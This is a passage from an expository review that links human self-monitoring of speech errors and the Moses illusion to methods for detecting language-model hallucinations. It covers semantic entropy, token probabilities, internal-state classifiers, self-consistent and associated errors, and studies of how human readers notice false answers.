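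Larger studies avoid this problem by counting any attempt at correction, or any remark such as "no, not that". *Brain Structures and Cognitive Abilities Important for the Self-Monitoring of Speech Errors* (Mandal, Fama and colleagues, 2020) used this method with people with aphasia as they named pictures. On average, the participants noticed 39% of their errors of sound and 38% of their errors of meaning, but different abilities predicted the two scores. People who noticed more errors of sound tended to speak more fluently and do better on a measure of executive control, while those who noticed more errors of meaning tended to be better at matching spoken words to pictures.

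The link between noticing errors of meaning and understanding words seems to favour the comprehension account. But Nozari reports that among 29 people with aphasia, how often they noticed these errors depended on the estimated strength of their connections between meanings and words, not on their comprehension scores. The matching test also may not distinguish between the accounts, because participants had to choose among pictures of related things. Someone who confuses related meanings would struggle both with that and with choosing words when speaking.

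People with aphasia also reject a word without offering another more often after errors of meaning (38%) than after errors of sound (8%). Nozari takes such rejections as evidence that people can detect an error without having the right word to compare it with. But a person who says "dog" while looking at a picture of a cat can tell from the picture that the word is wrong, even if "cat" won't come to mind. The evidence therefore supports separate monitoring of meaning and sound more strongly than it supports conflict as the way people detect errors.

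### Errors that never enter a corpus

In the corpus of Alderete and colleagues, speakers corrected word substitutions more often when the two words were related in meaning. The rate works out at 83.5% for all related substitutions, compared with 75.5% for unrelated ones. Speakers corrected 79.5% of synonym substitutions and 88.7% of substitutions by a broader or narrower term. If errors close in meaning were harder to catch, speakers should have corrected them less often than unrelated ones.

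Collectors of speech errors can easily overlook a synonym substitution that the speaker doesn't correct. The errors they miss never enter the corpus, so its correction rates leave them out.

This selection can reverse a real difference. In the example below, which uses invented numbers, speakers correct far fewer synonym errors than unrelated ones, and collectors usually overlook the synonym errors that speakers don't correct.

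| | Synonyms | Unrelated words |
|---|---|---|
| Errors made | 100 | 100 |
| Corrected by the speaker | 40 | 70 |
| Corrected errors that enter the corpus | 36 | 63 |
| Uncorrected errors that enter the corpus | 9 | 21 |
| Correction rate in the corpus | 80% | 75% |

The last row is close to the real rates, even though speakers in the example miss 60% of their synonym errors and only 30% of the others. The real rates may be accurate, but we can't tell from them whether speakers miss errors close in meaning more often than other errors. The same is true of Meringer's figures.

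Picture naming reduces the problem because the researcher knows the intended word and can identify an error even when the speaker doesn't notice it. In Mandal and colleagues' picture-naming study, participants caught errors of meaning about as often as errors of sound. But they had aphasia, and the study excluded people who made fewer than five errors of the relevant kind. For healthy people, the best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers plant the wrong word.

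### The Moses illusion

"How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Many people answer "two", although they know that the man in the story was Noah. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion, or more generally a semantic illusion. (Kim and colleagues borrowed the second name for a different phenomenon in language models.)

Erickson and Mattson first studied the Moses illusion in 1981, in three experiments. *The how and the when of semantic illusions* (Fernandes, Gomes and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiments, and *Moses and the Ark* (Büttner, 2002) tabulates the results. In the first experiment, participants read questions aloud before answering, so they could not have skipped over the wrong name. They still missed it 52.3% of the time, even though the researchers checked that they knew the relevant facts. In the second, participants judged statements such as "Moses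 took two animals of each kind on the Ark" as true or false, and missed 26.5% of the wrong names.

The third experiment varied the names. Participants missed 35.8% of the original wrong names, 33.2% of those chosen for similar meaning and 13.5% of those chosen for similar sound. A later review gives a higher figure for the related names, apparently repeating the result of the first experiment. The 13.5% figure overstates the effect of sound because one odd question produced almost all of it. The rates for the four questions were 0%, 0%, 1% and 53%.

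Later experiments in Büttner's table confirm that meaning matters. Dutch participants missed 29% of closely related names and 16% of distantly related ones. Hannon and Daneman (2001) varied both the wrong word and how strongly the rest of the question suggested the right answer. These are the shares of wrong words that people noticed:

| | Closely related word | Less related word |
|---|---|---|
| Strong context | 53% | 64% |
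| Weak context | 56% | 68% |

People were 11 or 12 percentage points less likely to notice a wrong word when it was closely related to the right one, and 3 or 4 points less likely when the context was strong. In a French experiment, people missed 34.1% of wrong names when the sentence emphasized something else, but 9.2% when it began by emphasizing the name, as in "It was Moses who".

### Does similar sound hide an error?

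*The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions* (Shafto and MacKay, 2000) argued that sound also matters. One type of question was about the famous words Louis Armstrong spoke as he stepped onto the moon. The astronaut was Neil Armstrong, not the jazz musician Louis Armstrong.

Participants read each question with the important words left blank, heard those words through headphones and repeated them aloud. This made it unlikely that they misheard the name. According to Büttner's table, they noticed 67% of the wrong names that were related to the correct name in meaning, 77% of those related in sound and 91% of unrelated ones.

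In a second experiment, some wrong names resembled the right one in both sound and meaning. For example, Lyndon Johnson and Andrew Johnson share a surname, and both were US vice presidents who became president after an assassination. Participants noticed 51% of these wrong names, compared with 70% of those related only in meaning and 91% of unrelated names. Shafto and MacKay report that people missed names related only in sound about as often as names related only in meaning.

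The effects of meaning and sound seem to add up. People missed 9% of unrelated names and 30% of those related in meaning, a difference of 21 points. If sound adds another 21 points, they should miss 51% of names related in both ways, which is close to the 49% they actually missed.

However, Büttner objects that two people called Armstrong share more than a sound. "Armstrong" alone is the right name for a question about the moon landing, so a listener who pays little attention to "Louis" has no reason to object. People may miss the error because the name is partly correct, not because it sounds similar. Shafto and MacKay also didn't check whether participants knew the facts, so ignorance may explain some of the misses. Erickson and Mattson used names that resembled the right ones only in sound, and these had little effect. Similar form probably helps to hide an error, but the best evidence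 comes from names that share a whole word.

### Why people overlook a word they have read

Shafto and MacKay explain the illusion with a network much like Dell's. The word "Moses" activates ideas such as "biblical figure", which activate "Noah". The ark and the animals also activate "Noah", so it becomes more active than "Moses", and people answer as if they had read "Noah". Much the same spread of activation can therefore lead a speaker to say the wrong word and a listener to miss it.

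Another explanation, called partial matching, is that people compare a question only roughly with what they remember and accept a good enough fit. This usually works, because everyday speech is full of small inaccuracies. In *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020) tested whether people were just being polite or lazy. They told participants that some questions might be unanswerable and offered "can't say" as an option for every question. Participants still gave the illusory answer to 49% of the distorted questions, and paying them for correct answers reduced the illusion only slightly.

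People who miss a wrong word may still sense that something is wrong. *Moses illusions, fast and slow* (Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys, 2025) reports that participants who missed the wrong word were less confident in their answers than when they answered normal questions, even when they had to answer quickly while doing a second task. Their doubt was too weak to make them reject the question.

### A fifth prediction

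These findings add a prediction about which errors people and monitoring systems will miss.

5. Errors escape most often when they fit the context and resemble the right item. Readers who know the right answer should overlook a false name more often if it belongs to someone in the same field, and more often still if it shares a surname with the right person. Readers who don't know the answer can't recognize the error from memory, however obvious it is to others. A monitor based on conflict should have a different weakness, because it responds to close competition and not to falsehood. If a language model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.48 and "Canberra" 0.45, such a monitor would raise an alarm. If the model gives "Sydney" 0.95, the monitor would miss the error, even though any reader who knows Australia's capital could catch it.

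## Which confabulations detectors and readers miss

A monitor like the one in the conflict account of speech is easy to build for a language model, because the software already computes how likely each competing token was. Many tools for detecting false answers measure this competition, so they should miss errors that the model makes when there is little of it (prediction 5).

### How detectors work

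Researchers usually score a detector by its AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect detector scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores 0.5.

The simplest detectors take the average or lowest token probability in an answer and treat a low value as a warning. This approach is close to the conflict account, but some of the conflict it picks up is harmless. For example, "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" compete as strings of tokens, although they give the same answer.

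Semantic entropy avoids this problem. The software asks the same question several times at a temperature above zero and groups the answers by meaning, so that two answers belong together if each implies the other. In its simplest form, the score is

$$SE = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$. If five of ten answers mean "Canberra" and five mean "Sydney", the score is 0.69. If nine mean "Sydney", it is 0.33. If all ten do, it is 0, but it would also be 0 if all ten meant "Canberra".

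Another method is to ask the model whether its own answer is true and measure the probability of the reply "True". This is more like Levelt's perceptual loop, because the model processes its answer the same way it processes text from anyone else.

Researchers can also train a classifier to tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones, using the model's internal vector at a chosen layer and token. The classifier learns whatever distinguishes the wrong answers from the right ones in its training data, which may or may not be conflict. Neither account of human monitoring includes a close counterpart to this method.

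How well a detector works depends heavily on which token it is applied to. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) tested classifiers on trivia answers from a seven-billion-parameter version of Mistral. The AUROC was 0.71 at the last token of the response and 0.85 at the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. It was 0.76 at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. Part of the signal therefore shows whether the model can answer the question at all, similar to the signals for familiar names in Gemma and Claude.

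Orgad and colleagues also found that classifiers worked on new tasks only if these required skills similar to those in the tasks they were trained on. In some cases, the model's internal states indicated the right answer even though the model consistently gave a wrong one. We would expect this if some confabulations resemble slips.

### Errors that the model repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much detectors depend on disagreement among a model's answers. They took the model's most likely answer to each question, sampled 15 more, and called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. They then tested detectors on science and trivia questions, using four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives the range of AUROC scores.

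| Detector | Errors that varied | Errors repeated in every sample |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Classifier on internal states | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy collapses by definition, because if every sample repeats the error, the entropy is zero and no right answer can score lower. The other rows are more informative. Token probabilities lost 0.19 on average, while asking the model lost 0.12 and the classifiers lost 0.10. So the methods closest to conflict monitoring lost the most, as expected from prediction 5, but the others also did worse.

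Tan and colleagues found that larger models made far fewer errors that varied across samples, but about as many that repeated. They tested two model families with sizes from 1 to 72 billion parameters. If the trend continues, sampling will catch a shrinking share of errors.

Different models seldom make the same error. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent one. The team therefore had a second model read each answer and added a classifier trained on that model's internal states. This raised the scores on self-consistent errors to 0.81–0.93. In one test, a second model with three billion parameters raised the score from 0.825 to at most 0.845, and one with 70 billion raised it to 0.879. The larger model may have helped more simply because it knew more of the answers, not because it was better at detecting signs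 of error.

### Errors that look like recall

Cheang and colleagues offer an explanation for why some errors leave so little trace. They asked models for people's parents, spouses and dates of birth. They identified associated hallucinations by how much the next-token probabilities changed when attention to the person's name was blocked. They measured this change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. An associated hallucination might occur if a strong link between Barack Obama and Chicago led a model to say that he was born there.

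Inside the model, associated errors closely resembled right answers. In a late layer of LLaMA-3-8B, the vectors at the last token of the question were widely scattered for both, with an average similarity of about 0.2 on a scale where 1 means identical direction. For errors without a strong link to the subject, it was about 0.5. These unassociated errors form a cluster, which makes them easier to detect:

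| Signal in LLaMA-3-8B | AUROC, unassociated errors | AUROC, associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Agreement between five samples | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Vector for the subject | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Vector at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |

Cheang and colleagues conclude that these signals show whether a model is recalling something, rather than whether what it recalls is true. That would also explain why classifiers score so well in ordinary tests. Since 84% of the errors in this study were unassociated, a detector that scored 0.93 on those and only 0.69 on the rest would still score 0.89 overall.

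Some of the gap comes from how the labels are defined. Blocking the name changes little if the model was already spreading its probability over many answers, so a wrong answer usually needs a fairly high probability to count as associated. As expected, then, the answer's probability doesn't reveal that it is wrong. But corrupting the vectors for the subject and for the last token also affected associated errors and right answers in similar ways, which the labels don't guarantee.

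Training the model to refuse had the same problem. The team fine-tuned LLaMA to decline 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated errors and keep its answers to 1,000 it had answered correctly. On new questions, it refused 82% of those with unassociated errors but only 28% of those with associated errors, about the same rate as for questions it had previously answered correctly (29.5%). When the team trained it on associated errors instead, it still refused only 33% of new questions with such errors.

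Associated errors matter most on popular subjects, where they are most common. At one typical setting, a classifier caught 87% of unassociated errors and wrongly flagged 8% of right answers. A classifier trained on associated errors caught only 60% of them and wrongly flagged 32% of right answers. Associated errors make up 29% of the errors about the most popular subjects, but they would make up more than half of the errors missed by a single detector with these two catch rates.

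### Errors that no rewording corrects

Kim and colleagues applied their rewording test to trivia answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using 30 wordings of each question, several instructions and five decoding settings. An error is correctable, which they call a "semantic illusion", if at least one of these variations produced the right answer. It is uncorrectable, which they call a "confabulation", if none did and the model never expressed doubt. They label the remaining errors as expressed uncertainty.

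The proportions depend heavily on whether the instructions invite the model to say "I don't know". Without the invitation, 62% of the errors were correctable, 36% uncorrectable and 2% uncertain. With it, 64% were correctable, 4% uncorrectable and 32% uncertain. So given the option, the model would say "I don't know" to most of the uncorrectable questions.

The team then re-evaluated 14 published methods for detecting or repairing hallucinations, giving each only the original questions. The clearest difference was in repair. Methods that rely on uncertainty corrected about 30% of the correctable errors they flagged, but only 2–4% of the uncorrectable ones. Methods that bring in outside knowledge corrected about 20% of the uncorrectable errors.

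Kim and colleagues also conclude that uncorrectable errors are the hardest to detect, but the evidence for this is weaker. Detectors based on uncertainty missed the following shares:

| Labels | Correctable errors missed | Uncorrectable errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| Without "I don't know" | 35.6% | 34.2% |
| With "I don't know" | 35.9% | 50.4% |

The gap appears only in the second row, where uncorrectable errors are the 4% that the model asserted even when it could have declined. The methods also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points around the 50.4%. Across all the methods, including those that don't use uncertainty, detection of uncorrectable errors was 6% lower even without the option to decline. Methods that use internal states detected uncorrectable errors better than correctable ones.

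### Are slip-like errors the hardest to detect?

People who make a slip know what they should have said, so the closest equivalent in a model is an error that it can correct when asked differently. Kim and colleagues did not find these errors the hardest to detect, however. Associated errors, which depend on something the model has learned about the subject, also resemble slips, and they are much harder to detect than other errors.

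The two findings are compatible, because the studies measured different things. Blocking attention shows whether an answer depends on the subject of the question. Rewording shows whether the model can produce the right answer. An error can therefore fall into any of four groups:

| | Some rewording gives the right answer | No rewording does |
|---|---|---|
| Answer depends strongly on the subject | The model says Obama was born in Chicago, but says Honolulu when asked differently | The model says Chicago every time |
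| Answer doesn't | A lucky guess, or a fact that only some wordings retrieve | Plain ignorance |

Only the top left group closely resembles slips, and neither study shows how large it is. Most of the uncorrectable errors that turned into "I don't know" probably came from ignorance, which would fit Cheang and colleagues' finding that guesses can be detected well from internal states. The few that the model kept asserting may be false beliefs rather than slips, which would put them in the top right group.

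Some errors probably also count as correctable only because the model guessed right on another wording. For the typical correctable question, the model answered correctly on only 13–17% of the wordings. A model with a 5% chance of guessing right on each attempt would have a 79% chance of doing so at least once in 30 independent attempts. Answers to similar wordings aren't independent, so the real figure would be lower, but it could still be substantial.

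*When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing slips directly. The researchers used the test described earlier, in which a model chooses between two similar scientists, and looked separately at the questions where other checks had shown that the model knew the relevant facts. On these, semantic entropy scored 0.518 for Llama 3.1 8B, barely above chance. Three classifiers that use internal states scored between 0.573 and 0.730.

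Whether the model had the right answer available made little difference to these detectors. Semantic entropy did almost as badly on the full set of questions (0.528), and all three classifiers did slightly worse there. Along with Kim and colleagues' results, this suggests that confident errors are hard to detect in either case.

Knowledge does seem to affect how the model behaves when researchers disturb it. In one example from Tong and colleagues, the model has to choose whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart is the musician who recorded for Warner Bros. Records but was not associated with the All-Stars. The label fits both men, and the second clue rules out Clapton, but the model chooses him. The team attributes this error to "Warner Bros. Records" being more strongly linked to Clapton than to Stewart.

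Their detector looks for such links in two stages:

1. It neutralizes each important phrase in turn, by replacing its vectors with an average vector, and measures how far the preference between the two answers shifts.
2. It removes an influential phrase and repeats the measurements on what is left. If the phrase was misleading, the right answer should now take over. If the phrase was the evidence for a right answer, the model should become unsure instead.

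A classifier trained on these measurements scored 0.910 when the model knew the facts and 0.794 on all questions. Conflict monitoring detects competition that is already visible, whereas this method weakens the winning answer to test whether it was suppressing a better one. The visible signs of competition were slight, as pairs of phrases pushed the model towards opposite answers 19.3% of the time when it was wrong and 13.7% of the time when it was right.

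However, the method's success doesn't prove the explanation, because the method scored even higher, 0.949, on trivia questions where the team attributed only 11% of errors to misleading phrases and 48% to false knowledge. The method also needs two candidate answers to compare, and most users' questions don't include them.

To find out how far the categories overlap, researchers could apply both tests to the same errors. Cheang and colleagues' questions about spouses and birth dates would suit this, because a guess would rarely be right. They would reword each question, count an error as correctable only if the model then answered correctly more often than it would by guessing, and run the same detectors on all four groups. Detection rates would differ between the table's columns if detection depended on whether the model had the right answer, and between its rows if detection depended on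 how strongly the subject drove the answer.

### What readers notice

The most direct evidence on whether people miss errors close to the truth comes from *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), in which 419 people rated the accuracy of genuine answers and of versions with minor or major hallucinations. They rated the genuine answers most truthful, followed by those with minor hallucinations and then those with major ones. A warning about possible inaccuracies helped them detect the false versions without significantly reducing their trust in the genuine ones.

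This supports prediction 5, but "minor" is a broad category. A more precise test would change a single name and vary how closely the replacement resembles the right one, as Erickson and Mattson did with Moses and Noah. It would also measure which readers knew the right answer, to distinguish ignorance from inattention.

Other studies suggest that readers judge answers largely by how well they are written. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) found that 58% of users who had experienced hallucinations recognized them mainly by poor content. But people can describe only the errors they noticed, so the well-written ones are missing from such surveys, just as unnoticed synonym substitutions are missing from collections of slips. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), a small, largely qualitative study, evaluators relied more on fluency and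 form as the tasks became denser, and accepted well-formed wrong answers as credible.

*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) goes further and concludes that its participants could not detect hallucinations in a model's explanations, but its estimate is too imprecise to support that. Whether an explanation contained a hallucination had no significant effect on whether participants thought it did. However, the 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter to about ten times the odds of their thinking so when there was no hallucination, so they may have been quite good at detecting them.

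In *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) searched readers' brain activity for traces of errors they had missed. The 27 participants looked at each picture for six seconds, then read a model's description of it one word at a time. Half of the 120 descriptions contained a false detail. Participants judged 84% of the descriptions correctly. They caught 91% of false relations, 89% of false objects and 86% of false attributes, but these differences were not statistically significant. Since all three rates are above the overall average, participants must have made more mistakes on the true descriptions, wrongly rejecting about a fifth of them.

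Zhu and colleagues found that when participants caught an error, their brain's response to the false word differed from its response to correct words, starting within about a tenth of a second. There was no significant difference at any point when participants missed the error. Associated errors may be similar, since in both cases a missed error seems to produce internal activity like that produced by correct text.

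But each person missed only about seven errors, so a weak response could easily have gone undetected. The team's classifiers could distinguish caught errors from correct words, with scores of 0.80 to 0.94 for single words, but couldn't distinguish missed errors from correct words. If missed errors really produced the same response as correct words, the classifiers should also have been able to distinguish missed errors from caught ones. They couldn't, probably because they had too few missed errors to learn from. The result therefore doesn't contradict the finding that people who fall for the Moses illusion are less confident than usual.

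### Errors that a lookup catches

Readers and detectors often miss different errors. A detector that compares samples may easily catch a wrong birthday for an obscure person, an error few readers could spot. But it misses any error the model repeats every time, even one most readers would recognize.

Errors that are closer to the truth can be harder for both detectors and readers to catch. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) tested detectors that represent the meaning of a text as a vector. They caught 88–97% of the false answers in a standard benchmark, which were often far from the truth in meaning. They caught 69–78% of false answers written by people, which were closer to the truth, where guessing would give 50%. False answers written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 were closer still, but on average they were about as hard to detect as those written by people, so closeness isn't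 the whole explanation.

Comparing an answer with a reliable source avoids many of these problems, because it doesn't depend on the model's confidence or the reader's memory. In *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization* (Kamei, Sakata and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 checked 605 sentences against documents about fictional companies. It flagged all 104 false or unsupported sentences and only 19 of the other 501. GPT-5 had also written the documents and the answers, so real text would probably be harder to check.

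People made less use of the same documents. Twelve participants answered quiz questions about the material while viewing a model's response, and they could click a button to open the documents. They got 78% right without highlights and 84–88% right when the interface highlighted suspect sentences. They preferred the version that also explained each warning, but Kamei and colleagues found no further gain in accuracy from the explanations. Accuracy was lower in an exploratory test with deliberately wrong labels, so readers may rely on the highlights instead of checking for themselves.

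Invented references and package names are the easiest confabulations to catch. A search of a library catalogue or package registry can show that an item doesn't exist, even if the model names it every time and it looks plausible to an expert. Reviewers missed the false citations in the NeurIPS papers, but many of those citations led to no real paper. Searching a package registry gives less protection once an attacker has registered the invented name.

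A lookup can still fail if it checks too little. FActScore missed merged biographies because it checked each fact separately. Similarly, a search for the title alone would accept a false reference with a real title. In Tong and colleagues' test, software that checked the description against one scientist's profile scored 0.717 on the questions where the model knew the facts, because most of the description fitted both people. Comparing the description with both profiles raised the score to 0.926.
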